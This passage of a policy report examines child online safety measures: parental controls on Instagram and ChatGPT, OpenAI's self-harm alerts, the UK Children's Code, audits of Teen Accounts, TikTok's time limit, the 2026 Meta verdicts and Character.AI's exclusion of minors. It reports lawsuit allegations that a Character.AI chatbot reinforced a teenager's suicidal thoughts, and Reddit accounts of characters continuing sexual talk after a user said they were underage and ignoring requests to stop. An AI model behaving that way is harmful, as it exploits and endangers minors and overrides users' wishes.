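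MYST also provides little evidence about Meta's own tools, because the reported findings concern supervision in general. If a tenth of the families had turned on Instagram's supervision, that would be only about 100 families, and the true number may well have been lower. The study therefore does not show whether Meta's controls work, and it does not support the company's longstanding claim to parents and lawmakers that they were an important protection.

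By contrast, the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that promotes marriage and family life, found that children were far less likely to spend four or more hours a day on social media if they had more self-control, or if their parents restricted screen time, supervised them and had a strong relationship with them. This is also only a correlation, and such families differ from others in many ways. Both findings may be right, since parents can reduce the hours a teenager spends on an app without improving her self-control during the remaining hours.

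Meta's lawyers replied that MYST asked teenagers whether they felt they used social media too much, not whether they were addicted. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, drew the same distinction in his testimony, defining "problematic use" as spending more time on Instagram than someone feels good about. He had approved the study but said he could not remember it. The distinction between overuse and clinical addiction is fair, but it does little to defend the controls, because parents who set time limits are usually trying to prevent overuse.

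### Who is responsible

Meta generally holds that parents know their teenagers best and should have the final say. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) points out that parents can limit a teenager to as little as 15 minutes a day. In court, the company's lawyers attributed much of the Los Angeles plaintiff's troubles to her family and her life outside the apps. Her lawyers answered that her mother had tried to stop her from using them and had sometimes taken her phone away.

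According to Education Week (2026), the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in how they designed or ran their platforms, that this negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm, and that the companies had failed to warn users adequately. The verdict means that offering parental controls did not excuse the companies from making the product itself reasonably safe. It does not mean that parents have no responsibility or that supervision is useless.

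Some evidence about hidden accounts is more damaging to the case for Meta's parental controls than MYST is. Lanier (2026), in *Testimony of Rachel Lanier*, told the Senate that internal documents showed Meta knew teenagers used second Instagram accounts to hide their activity from parents, and that it created a team to increase the use of such accounts. Lanier was one of the plaintiff's lawyers, so this is one side's reading of the documents, but if it is right, Meta was promoting a way around its own controls.

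### ChatGPT's controls and alerts

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A month earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide had sued the company, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025).

ChatGPT's parental controls work only if both the parent and the teenager agree to them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, either can invite the other, and their accounts are linked once the invitation is accepted. The parent can then block ChatGPT during chosen hours and manage settings such as voice mode, image generation and saved memories. From July 2026, parents could also make new chats open by default in Study Mode, which guides students through a problem with questions.

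The Decoder reports that a teenager cannot change the settings that a parent has chosen. But she can unlink her account from the parent's, in which case OpenAI notifies the parent. This is probably good enough for a family on reasonable terms, because the parent can then talk to her about it. It does little for a parent whose teenager refuses the controls. The controls also don't apply to a second account that her parents don't know about. OpenAI's age-prediction system may still give that account the teenage version of ChatGPT, but nobody will receive an alert about it.

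ChatGPT's parental controls can alert parents when something seems seriously wrong, but they do not show parents their child's conversations. Automated software first looks for signs of possible self-harm. *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the system then sends the exchange to specially trained staff, who may alert the parent. The Decoder adds that OpenAI may contact emergency services if necessary. The notification contains limited information, so OpenAI's reviewers read private messages that the parents never see.

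OpenAI has since widened the alerts. Under a July 2026 update to *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta*, the Finnish edition of the launch page, the company also notifies parents if it bans their teenager's linked account for violent activity. The update excludes fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger, presumably to avoid false alarms. In August, OpenAI added notifications about eating disorders, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

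OpenAI does not appear to have published figures on how many families have linked accounts, how many alerts it has sent, how many of those were false alarms, or how many emergencies it has missed. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, the company acknowledges that its automated systems can make mistakes, but it does not say how often.

A hypothetical example shows why these figures matter. Suppose that a million teenagers have linked accounts and that 1,000 of them are in serious danger in a given month. Software that catches 90% of those in danger and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 10,900 flags, of which only 900 are correct. Human reviewers then check the flags. If they set a high bar for alerting parents, fewer parents will get a false alarm over something like a history essay, but the reviewers will dismiss more real emergencies. Without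 data on both kinds of error, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether it has struck the right balance.

Low uptake could still matter more than either error. If 5% of teenagers have linked accounts, the system and its reviewers alert parents to 80% of real emergencies on those accounts, and the parent's response helps half the time, the alerts would help in 2% of all emergencies. Perfect detection would raise that to only 2.5%, whereas linking half of all teenagers' accounts would raise it to 20%. These estimates may be too high, because the families who link accounts are probably not the ones whose children are most at risk.

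Timing could also make the alerts less effective. If the 14-year-old typing at one in the morning has a linked account, the software may flag her message within seconds, but a reviewer still has to read it, and her parents may be asleep.

### Meta AI and Google Gemini

In October 2026, Meta extended supervision to its Meta AI app, where parents can see the topics their teenagers ask about but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). Parents can also restrict what their teenagers do in the app, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026). A list of topics gives parents more regular information than ChatGPT's alerts do, but they have to read it, and "health" could mean a sprained ankle or an eating disorder. Google's Family Link lets parents switch Gemini on or off and requires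 their consent before a child can use it. One advantage is that the chatbot stays off if a parent does nothing. But this works only when the child uses an account that Google knows is a child's, and the switch does not make conversations safer once a parent has consented.

### What parents say they want

In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 what they would like instead. They showed the parents 12 invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot, most of which looked harmless at first glance. In one, a child asks whether she can climb onto the roof to see the stars better.

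Parents worried about replies that took such questions at face value. They wanted the chatbot to find out what the child meant, correct misunderstandings, use language suited to the child's age and explain any refusal. For some problems, they wanted it to refer the child to a person. Most also wanted an immediate alert, such as a text message, when a child raised a sensitive topic. They wanted all of this to reflect their family's values and their child's age, but most existing controls determined only whether, when and where a child could use a chatbot.

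Much of this list concerns how the chatbot itself behaves. A company could train its chatbot to ask a child what she means, or to suggest talking to an adult, without waiting for a parent to change a setting. Parents' input is needed mainly on values and on which topics should trigger an alert.

The study is small and covers what parents say they want rather than what they would use. Driscoll and colleagues showed parents single exchanges, so the study also gives little idea of how they would handle a problem that develops over weeks. More detailed controls may reduce uptake. A parent who never got round to linking an account is unlikely to set rules for how a chatbot discusses religion, so good default settings probably matter more than a large number of options.

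### The case for leaving it to parents

Families reasonably disagree about much of what children discuss with chatbots. One family may want a 13-year-old to get frank answers about sex, while another would rather discuss it at home, so a single rule for all teenagers will be wrong for some of them. Parents may also know that their daughter is recovering from an eating disorder, which would make a conversation about dieting much more dangerous for her than for most of her classmates. And because parents know their child's age, they can set controls without giving a company the child's identity document.

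These reasons justify offering parental controls but only weakly support relying on them. Almost no family wants a chatbot to encourage self-harm, so differences in values do not justify making protection against it depend on a setting that parents must find. Controls make more sense where families do differ, such as on hours of use and sex education.

Unequal uptake is a serious objection to relying on parental controls. The California State Assembly cites research showing that parents with more money, education and social support are better placed to supervise their children online. MYST suggests that the teenagers with the least control over their social media use often have the hardest lives. A child whose parent has a drinking problem is probably less likely to have someone at home who links the accounts, reads the reports and responds calmly to an alert.

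Alerting a parent could put a teenager in more danger if her home is unsafe. She may be talking to a chatbot about a parent who hits her, or about being gay in a family that would throw her out. This is one reason to let teenagers unlink their accounts from a parent's, although a parent who frightens her can also pressure her to keep the accounts linked. Software cannot easily identify dangerous homes, and a human reviewer who sees only a short exchange may not be able to either.

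Even in a loving family, teenagers have some claim to privacy. The California State Assembly reports that 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave them one star, and some compared the apps to stalking. People who write reviews are often the angriest users, so this is a poor measure of what most children think. But the Assembly also cites a British finding that 40% of teenagers had taken steps to evade parental supervision, which suggests that the resentment extends beyond reviewers. Driscoll and colleagues note earlier research in which heavy reliance on restrictions left children less able to regulate themselves as they grew older.

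The main risk of parental controls on chatbots is that a teenager who expects the chatbot to alert her parents will tell it less, or will switch to one that sends no alerts. Showing parents topics or warnings instead of full conversations is a sensible compromise, but it may not reassure a teenager who wants to hide the very thing that triggers a warning. OpenAI could check whether teenagers use ChatGPT less, or stop mentioning distress, after their parents link accounts.

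## Redesigning social media for minors

Parental supervision tools leave most of the work to families. Regulators and courts have also pushed social media companies to change the product itself, for example by making teenagers' accounts private or limiting who can message them. Supporters of redesign often criticise age gates for lacking evidence, so it is fair to ask how many minors redesign reaches, how much harm it prevents, and whether teenagers switch to other services. Researchers know a good deal about which features companies have added and whether those features work as described, but very little about whether children are better off.

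### The UK Children's Code

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, took full effect in 2021. It covers any online service that under-18s are likely to use, even one not aimed at them. *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) lists its 15 standards. Privacy settings must be high by default, and location tracking and profiling must be off by default, unless the company can show a compelling reason. Companies must not nudge children into giving up data or turning off privacy protections, and must not use their data in ways known to damage their wellbeing.

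Because the code comes from data protection law, it applies when a company uses a child's data to choose what to show her, but not to harmful content as such. It therefore applies much more to a feed that keeps recommending diet videos to a 14-year-old than to cruel messages from a classmate.

Wood counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety between 2017 and 2024 in the public announcements of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. The busiest year was 2021, with 42 changes. About half of the changes (63) were on by default, 37 were tools that someone has to switch on, 21 gave families information, and seven offered support, such as ways to report a problem.

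Wood concluded that regulation was driving many of these changes. The timing supports this, and some of the changes, such as private accounts by default, are close to what the code requires. But bad publicity probably explains part of the 2021 peak, because Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, leaked the company's research on teenagers that year. Wood is also not neutral, since he oversaw the code's development as deputy head of the UK's data protection regulator. The research centre that published his count gets its funding from the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity whose chair had brought the measure to Parliament. These ties are more of a reason to be careful with his interpretation than with his count, which anyone can check.

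The larger problem is that a count of changes does not measure harm. A private account for every 13-year-old counts the same as a page of advice for parents, and a company could raise its total by announcing ten minor tools instead of making one big change. Companies make many safety announcements, and *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) collected 352 press releases and safety posts about YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Meta's platforms from 2019 to 2024. Wood acknowledged that his count did not measure effectiveness and left that to later research. Also, only eight of the 50 companies he wrote to for information replied.

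According to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), his follow-up study, covering 2024 to 2026, recorded 108 changes across 70 platforms, but the four largest companies had moved away from defaults and towards tools such as parental controls. 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026) criticises this for shifting responsibility onto children. A more innocent explanation, which Posos Devrani also considers in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* (2026), may be that the big companies had already built their main defaults, since a change such as making accounts private by default can only be made once.

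Posos Devrani mainly objects that the rules reward companies for changes they report themselves. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a company that follows the regulator's codes of practice counts as having met its legal duty, so it has little legal reason to do more if children are still being harmed. She wants independent testers with access to the platforms' data to check whether the changes work.

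The available data on outcomes are discouraging. Internet Matters' *Children's Wellbeing in a Digital World* (2026), the fifth annual index from a British online-safety organisation, found no significant shift in children's experiences of online harm. Ofcom's surveys also showed little change. Things might have got worse without the code, and neither source has a comparison group to rule this out. But anyone who treats flat survey results as evidence against age checks should also treat them as evidence against design rules.

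### Instagram's Teen Accounts

The best-known redesign is Instagram's Teen Accounts, which Meta launched in September 2024 and automatically applies to users under 18. The accounts are private by default, limit messages from strangers, and have the strictest settings for sensitive content. Instagram also shows teenagers a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes of use in a day and mutes notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen any of these settings.

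In October 2025 Meta added a content setting to Instagram modelled on films rated for ages 13 and over. Users under 18 cannot leave it without a parent's permission. According to Meta's *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026), the setting hides posts with strong language or certain risky stunts and blocks searches for terms such as "alcohol". Meta's AI is also supposed to avoid giving teenagers replies that would be out of place in such a film.

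Most teenagers keep these settings. Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* reports that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds have stayed in the default restrictions, though a footnote limits this figure to the United States. The figure for the newer content setting is nine in ten, according to Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026).

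These figures are good evidence that users tend to keep default settings, especially next to the 1.8% of teenagers who had opted into Instagram's break reminders. They don't show that teenagers like the restrictions, since a 14-year-old cannot opt out without asking a parent. In the model of net harm, they help estimate coverage, u, but not efficacy, e. Even coverage remains uncertain, because the 97% excludes teenagers whom Instagram mistakes for adults. Meta uses AI to look for these accounts, but the retention figure doesn't show how many it misses.

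Meta says teenagers in the new accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram overnight. These are the right things to measure, but the company gives no figures. Meta also asked Alice, an online-safety company, to test the newer settings. In its test, accounts in the default teenage setting saw 68% less mature content than accounts in a leading competitor's teenage version, and accounts in the strictest setting saw 96% less.

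That difference is large, but it doesn't show whether the redesign worked. It shows that Instagram did better than one rival, and the same difference could have arisen if Instagram had stayed the same and the rival had got worse. A test of the redesign would compare what teenagers see on Teen Accounts with what they saw before, or with what similar teenagers saw who had not yet received the change.

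Meta could probably make the second kind of comparison with data it already has. It introduced the new content setting in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in October 2025, and in other countries some months later. If the setting works, reports of upsetting content should have fallen first in those four countries. Meta also surveys users about bad experiences, so it would not have to rely on teenagers reporting posts.

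### Testing whether the features work

Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) describes a more direct test by Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower. He worked with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, and with campaign groups, two of them founded by bereaved parents. They tested 47 of the 53 items on Meta's own list of safety announcements for Instagram.

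Béjar ran a first round of tests in March 2025, and the academics worked with him on a second in June and July. They set up accounts for invented teenagers, parents and hostile strangers. They tested each feature by using Instagram first as an ordinary teenager would, then as a teenager trying to get round the feature, and then as an outsider trying to reach a teenager.

The researchers rated 30 safety features red, nine yellow and eight green. Red meant the feature no longer existed or someone could get past it in under three minutes. Yellow meant it worked with serious limitations, and green meant it worked fully and as described. In March, an adult could message a teenager who did not follow them, which Meta had said was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed this by the second round, but Instagram was still encouraging teenagers to follow adults they did not know, and those adults could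 then message them. The filter for offensive words let through an abusive message that the researchers sent from one teenage account to another. *Meta's safety features fail teens, child safety groups find* lists muting notifications at night and requiring a parent to approve changes among the features that worked.

Meta disputed the findings, saying the report misrepresented its efforts, according to TribLive. It also repeated its claims about sensitive content and unwanted contact.

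The results show that Meta advertised many protections that were weak or missing. They do not show how much harm the other protections prevented, and Fairplay says the tests did not measure how often teenagers come across harmful content. The ratings are also strict. A feature that reduced harm without preventing it entirely could be rated yellow at best. Child-resistant medicine caps seem to have prevented many deaths, but they would rate poorly on this scale because some children can open them.

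A filter that takes three minutes to evade may still protect a 13-year-old from self-harm posts they were not looking for, but it is nearly useless against an adult determined to contact children. The failures to prevent contact with strangers are therefore more worrying than the headline figure of 30 out of 47.

Alice's results and Béjar's could both be right. Alice measured how much mature content an account came across, and Béjar's team tested whether particular features worked as Meta had promised. Instagram could show teenagers far less mature content than a rival and still have a broken tool for blocking bullies. Meta also introduced the new content setting between the two sets of tests.

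Other research has similar findings, though much of it is small-scale or comes from campaigners. 5Rights Foundation's *Teen Accounts Case Study* (2025) called the new accounts a step forward but found that Instagram still recommended risky contacts and sexualised content to new teenage users. Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* relied on five volunteers aged 18 to 22, who ran teenage test accounts for two weeks. A later survey of teenagers themselves is more relevant. TIME reports that 56% said they had not reported harmful content or unwanted messages because they were "used to it now". Without a survey from before the change, this result does not show whether Teen Accounts helped.

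In the largest audit so far, researchers at the Cybersafety Research Center, run by New York University and Northeastern, tested 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube between December 2025 and June 2026. Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign group, supported the work. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, 51 of the 86 features failed. On Snapchat, adults' accounts could find and message teenagers' accounts without restriction. TikTok suggested more eating-disorder content to an account that had searched for it.

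A feature could fail this audit because it was missing, did not work, or was so deep in the settings that a child was unlikely to find it. A hidden tool that works still helps the few who find it, so the 59% failure rate overstates the share of features that are useless. But counting an unused tool as a failure is reasonable if the question is how many children it protects.

Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* reports that *The New York Times* replicated the report's findings, while Meta, Snap and YouTube contested them. Meta said most of the criticisms misrepresented its features or lacked evidence. TikTok's own review found that its features were working as intended, according to Egypt Independent. TikTok could settle the matter by publishing that review and the share of teenagers who use each feature.

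### TikTok's time limit and experiments on design

In 2023 TikTok set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for every user it knew to be under 18. The limit applied automatically, but a teenager who reached it could enter a passcode and keep watching.

TikTok's internal figures became public in October 2024, when Kentucky officials failed to redact a court filing properly. NPR's *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (2024) reports that teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107 with the app's time-limit tool, a reduction of 1.4%. The documents also show that TikTok judged the tool partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. TikTok replied that the lawsuit quoted old documents out of context, but it did not publish better figures.

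By comparison, the leaky US pornography laws cut viewing time by about 10%. So a measure in the behaviour layer can reach nearly everyone it is meant for and still have less effect than a leaky age gate. Like a seat-belt buzzer, a limit that anyone can dismiss starts automatically but protects a teenager only if she decides to stop.

In experiments on adults, stronger design changes have had clearer effects. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave some of their American participants an app for setting their own daily limits on social media and other tempting apps, and made many of the limits harder to override. Use of those apps fell by about 16%. These people had chosen their limits, so a limit imposed on an unwilling 15-year-old might do less. Still, the result suggests that the problem with TikTok's limit was how easily teenagers could dismiss it.

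Changing the feed can also reduce the time people spend on social media. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithmic feed of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with one that showed the newest posts first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, they report that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms over three months. This is strong evidence because the researchers assigned the feeds at random and the users did not have to do anything.

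It also shows that redesigns, like gates, can push users to other platforms. Some of the users with the less engaging feed on Instagram spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. The new feed also contained more posts from untrustworthy sources, because the algorithm had been filtering some of them out. A teenager using a feed without an algorithm might go to bed earlier but see more upsetting posts.

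Smaller experiments have had similar results. Schaffner and colleagues (2025) found that a group of 76 Netflix users watched less when they turned off autoplay, which starts the next episode automatically. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) asked people how they felt. Participants whose phones delivered notifications in three batches a day were in a better mood and felt more in control than those who got them as usual. Participants who got no notifications gained little and became more anxious about missing something. A company that silenced all notifications might therefore lose much of the benefit.

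These experiments show that companies can cut use substantially by changing a product's defaults, and that reminders alone are a poor substitute. None of them measured serious harm to minors, so they do not prove that redesign makes teenagers safer. The experiments also show that this kind of testing is feasible. Social media companies routinely test small changes on large groups of users, and could test safety features the same way if regulators required it.

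### The 2026 verdicts against Meta and Google

American courts have begun to accept that a company can be at fault for how it designs its product. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman known in court by her initials, K.G.M. She testified that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health problems (Newsday, 2026).

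The jury awarded her $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube's owner, Google. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, which allowed it to add $3 million in punitive damages. Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* reports that jurors split ten to two on the questions about negligent design. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

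To establish causation, jurors had to find that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. Under California law, such a factor must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause or even the main one. Meta argued that she had suffered abuse and had psychiatric conditions unrelated to social media, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Jurors could accept nearly all of this and still find against Meta if they thought Instagram had made her problems worse.

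Jurors in a civil case also need only find a claim more likely true than not, and these jurors heard about one person. She may have been unusually vulnerable, so the verdict could be correct even if social media does little harm to the average teenager. A mistaken verdict wouldn't rule out widespread harm either. Lawyers choose early test cases with care, so her experience is a poor guide to what is typical.

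The verdict is even weaker evidence about which design would have been safe. The finding of negligence does not separate the effects of autoplay, the feed and notifications, and nobody tested a redesigned Instagram on girls like the plaintiff. At least one juror also had a motive besides weighing the evidence on causation. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes her as saying, "We wanted them to feel it."

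Meta's broader defence is also inconclusive. The company points out that the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 with a major depressive episode fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, while social media use held steady or rose. This is some evidence against the idea that hours on social media drive teenage depression. But 2021 was the peak year in Wood's count of safety changes, so a supporter of redesign could credit those changes for the same fall. Neither argument is convincing without a way to separate the effects of social media from those of everything else that changed after the pandemic.

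The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case was largely about whether Meta had misled users about safety, including the risk of child sexual exploitation, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). It went further than the Los Angeles case in one respect, because in August the judge added $567 million and ordered changes to the product.

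*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) lists the changes, which include warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. The limit averages three hours a day, so it would affect only the heaviest users. This may be sensible if harm is concentrated among them, but it would not help a teenager who has a terrible experience in her first hour. *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the measures are to run for five years. They apply only in New Mexico, many depend on Meta knowing who is a minor, and Meta has said it will appeal.

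The verdicts may matter mainly because they change companies' incentives, as New York's legal pressure on landlords did with window guards. Six million dollars is a trivial sum for Meta, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and the company agreed to its proposed settlement with US states five months after losing in Los Angeles. However, fear of lawsuits could lead companies to favor features that look good in court, whether or not they protect anyone.

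### Design rules and their critics

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, wants lawmakers to regulate design instead of access. Iorio (2026), in *To protect kids online, don’t ban them from social media. Regulate design*, argues that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and feeds based on profiling cause many of the harms. A ban leaves these features in place, so lawmakers would still need design rules to protect children who get around it. Iorio doubts that a ban would add enough to those rules to justify restricting free speech.

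The first part of this argument is strong, and Australia's experience supports it, though less strongly than Iorio suggests. She writes that seven in ten Australians under 16 still had accounts months after the ban began. That is roughly right for children who had accounts before the law, but among all 10- to 15-year-olds in the regulator's survey, the figure was 42%.

The last step is weaker because it assumes that design rules would remove most of the harm, leaving little for a ban to prevent. If they removed only 1.4% of it, the proportion by which TikTok's time limit cut hours of use, a strong age gate could still prevent a great deal. Iorio does not estimate how much harm design rules would remove, and the record of the Children's Code and Teen Accounts does not provide an estimate either. Her legal argument does not depend on this assumption, but it applies only in the United States.

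María Angel, a legal scholar, and danah boyd, a researcher who has long studied teenagers' lives online, object to design rules. Their 2024 paper, *Techno-legal Solutionism*, examines the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a US bill that would make platforms responsible for preventing harms such as bullying and mental distress. They think such bills wrongly presume that companies could fix these complex problems by designing their products better. In *KOSA isn't designed to help kids*, a post on her newsletter, zephoria, boyd points out that schools have every incentive to stop bullying and have not managed to.

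This is a good objection to laws that hold a platform responsible for an outcome, because no setting on Instagram will make 13-year-olds kind to each other. A company held responsible this way may well do whatever is easiest to show a regulator, which is roughly what Posos Devrani thinks is already happening in Britain.

This objection is much weaker against rules about particular features. A law that stops platforms from recommending children to adult strangers assumes only that fewer introductions will lead to fewer bad contacts, not that design can cure loneliness or abuse. *Nerd Harder* (2025), a later paper on the same theme, accepts that design can influence outcomes but denies that it determines them. Injury prevention needs only influence, and padded dashboards reduced injuries without making anyone a better driver.

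The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the harm comes from the product, and less about feature rules than their titles suggest. When the harm comes from other people, as with bullying, a redesign can reduce contact or slow messages down, but it cannot change what the bully wants. Endless feeds fit Iorio's account better, since the company builds the feed and can change it. Chatbots fit it better still, because when a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt herself, the message comes from the model rather than another person, and the company that trained the model can work directly on its replies.

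## Character.AI's removal of minors from open-ended chat

Character.AI first tried to protect minors by changing its chatbots' replies, and in 2024 it promised a separate model for users under 18. A year later it decided this was not enough and removed minors from open-ended chat. Chat was its main feature, so this is the clearest case of an AI company excluding minors. There is very little public data on what happened afterwards.

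### From the Setzer lawsuit to the cut-off

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death. The company also settled several other families' lawsuits (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*).

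On the day Garcia sued, the company introduced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Futurism reports that the company also promised other safeguards, including stronger filters, notices about time spent, parental controls and eventually the separate model. The company did not promise to verify anyone's age, so a teenager who had signed up as an adult would probably have kept the adult version.

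Use by minors fell noticeably after these changes, according to Dataconomy. Some teenagers may have left because they disliked the stricter version. Others may have opened new accounts claiming to be adults, which would also have appeared as a decline in the company's data.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and reduce that limit over the following weeks (Fortune, 2025). The company said it was responding to questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

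This is the best argument for excluding minors rather than improving the teenage version. If the harm comes from an absorbing relationship that never has to end, a filter that catches every sexual or dangerous reply will not remove it. But Futurism noted that the announcement cited no internal safety research, so outsiders can't tell whether the teenage version had failed because its conversations were still harmful or because too many teenagers were using the adult one. If the second was the problem, the remedy would be better age checks rather than exclusion.

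On the day chat ended, the company launched Stories, in which a user picks two or three characters and a genre and steers the plot by choosing between branches (Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*). Minors could still read their old conversations. Stories gives teenagers far less room to confide in a character, which removes most of the chatbot's risk but also most of its appeal. Users had spent a much smaller share of their time on features other than chat, according to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a copy of a report by The Verge.

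### How the company decided who was a minor

Character.AI first used a model to predict users' ages from the characters they chose to talk to and other data from the site and third parties. Users the model classified as adults did not have to do anything. Users it flagged as minors could appeal with a selfie, and if that did not settle the matter, an outside company, Persona, asked for an identity document. Character.AI said it never saw these documents, according to PiunikaWeb (2025).

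This spares most adults from handing over a document, but minors who get through are much harder to notice than adults who are wrongly locked out, because a 15-year-old whom the model takes for an adult has no reason to complain. RoboRhythms' *Character AI Age Verification When the Selfie Locks You Out*, a post on a blog that earns money from affiliate links, describes adults stuck for days after a failed selfie. Such complaints are anecdotal and don't show how many minors the model misses. Character.AI does not appear to have published either error rate, though ChatGPT's system gives some idea of how accurate age prediction can be.

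The checks also started at different times, with the phase-out beginning in the United States on 24 November and reaching other countries later (TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*). PiunikaWeb found users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand who had noticed no change by the cut-off. Some American adults also said they had never had to prove their age, but this is expected when the model correctly classifies them as adults. An undated guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says the service asked only for a date of birth and was still "working to" exclude minors.

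### What is known about the effect

About 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, or roughly two million people, were expected to lose access to chat. That figure seems to be based on the ages users gave, so the true number of minors was probably higher. A year later, state attorneys general put the number of minors' accounts at 2.1 million out of more than 21 million American accounts, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Minors could keep an account for Stories, and many of the accounts may have been unused, so this does not mean that two million minors were still chatting.

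Nobody appears to have published figures on how many minors still chat with the characters or how many moved to other companion apps. Nobody outside the company seems to have tested whether minors can still get in, though a basic test would be cheap. Researchers could open accounts with adult birth dates, use them as a 14-year-old might, and count how many the system caught within a month. Béjar's team tested Instagram's features in much the same way.

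Although data is lacking, displacement to rival services matters here because the teenagers who were easiest to exclude were already using the safer version. Suppose that 60 of every 100 minors had given their real age and that the teenage version halved the harm to them, while the other 40 had posed as adults and got no such protection. If an unprotected minor suffers one unit of harm, the 60 honest ones suffer 30 units in total, and excluding them removes all 30. But if half of them move to a rival as risky as the adult version, they suffer 30 units there, which cancels the gain.

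In this example, finding one of the 40 who lied is more valuable than excluding one of the 60 who did not, so the new age model may have been the most useful part of the change. Even without any exclusion, the model could have helped by moving those 40 into the teenage version.

We don't know whether half is a realistic share. Americans moved about half of their blocked viewing time to other pornography sites, but an AI companion is harder to replace than a video. One alternative became unavailable soon afterwards, when Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it worked on a version for them (Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*), though general assistants remained available.

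### What teenagers write about restrictions and loss

Some of the best evidence on how teenagers experience these restrictions comes from Reddit. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) used keywords to search 895,600 public posts from 260 communities for subjects such as attachment, distress and overuse. They then used a language model to identify posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, based on clues such as mentions of exams and parents. Nobody verified the writers' ages. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95% of the posts labelled as written by teenagers were labelled correctly, but the model missed about a quarter of the posts that should have had that label.

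The language model also extracted 17,053 word-for-word quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped similar quotations, and two of the researchers reviewed the groups and sorted them into themes. Because the keywords favoured attachment and distress, the study shows what kinds of experience teenagers report but not how common they are. The posts cover several chatbots, and the paper does not date them, so they are not evidence about what happened after Character.AI's cut-off.

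One user wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health, but that they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Some users wanted targeted limits instead of exclusion, and one suggested sensible restrictions for younger users and a block on sexual material. Another user had left a platform because it asked for a face check, which they saw as a threat to their privacy.

Other posts support stronger protection. One user described a character that started flirting during a role-play and continued with sexual language and unwanted touching after the user said they were underage. This was a failure in the AI's behaviour, and preventing it did not require better age checks because the user had already stated their age. Users also described characters that carried on after a plain request to stop, which would be bad behaviour towards an adult as well.

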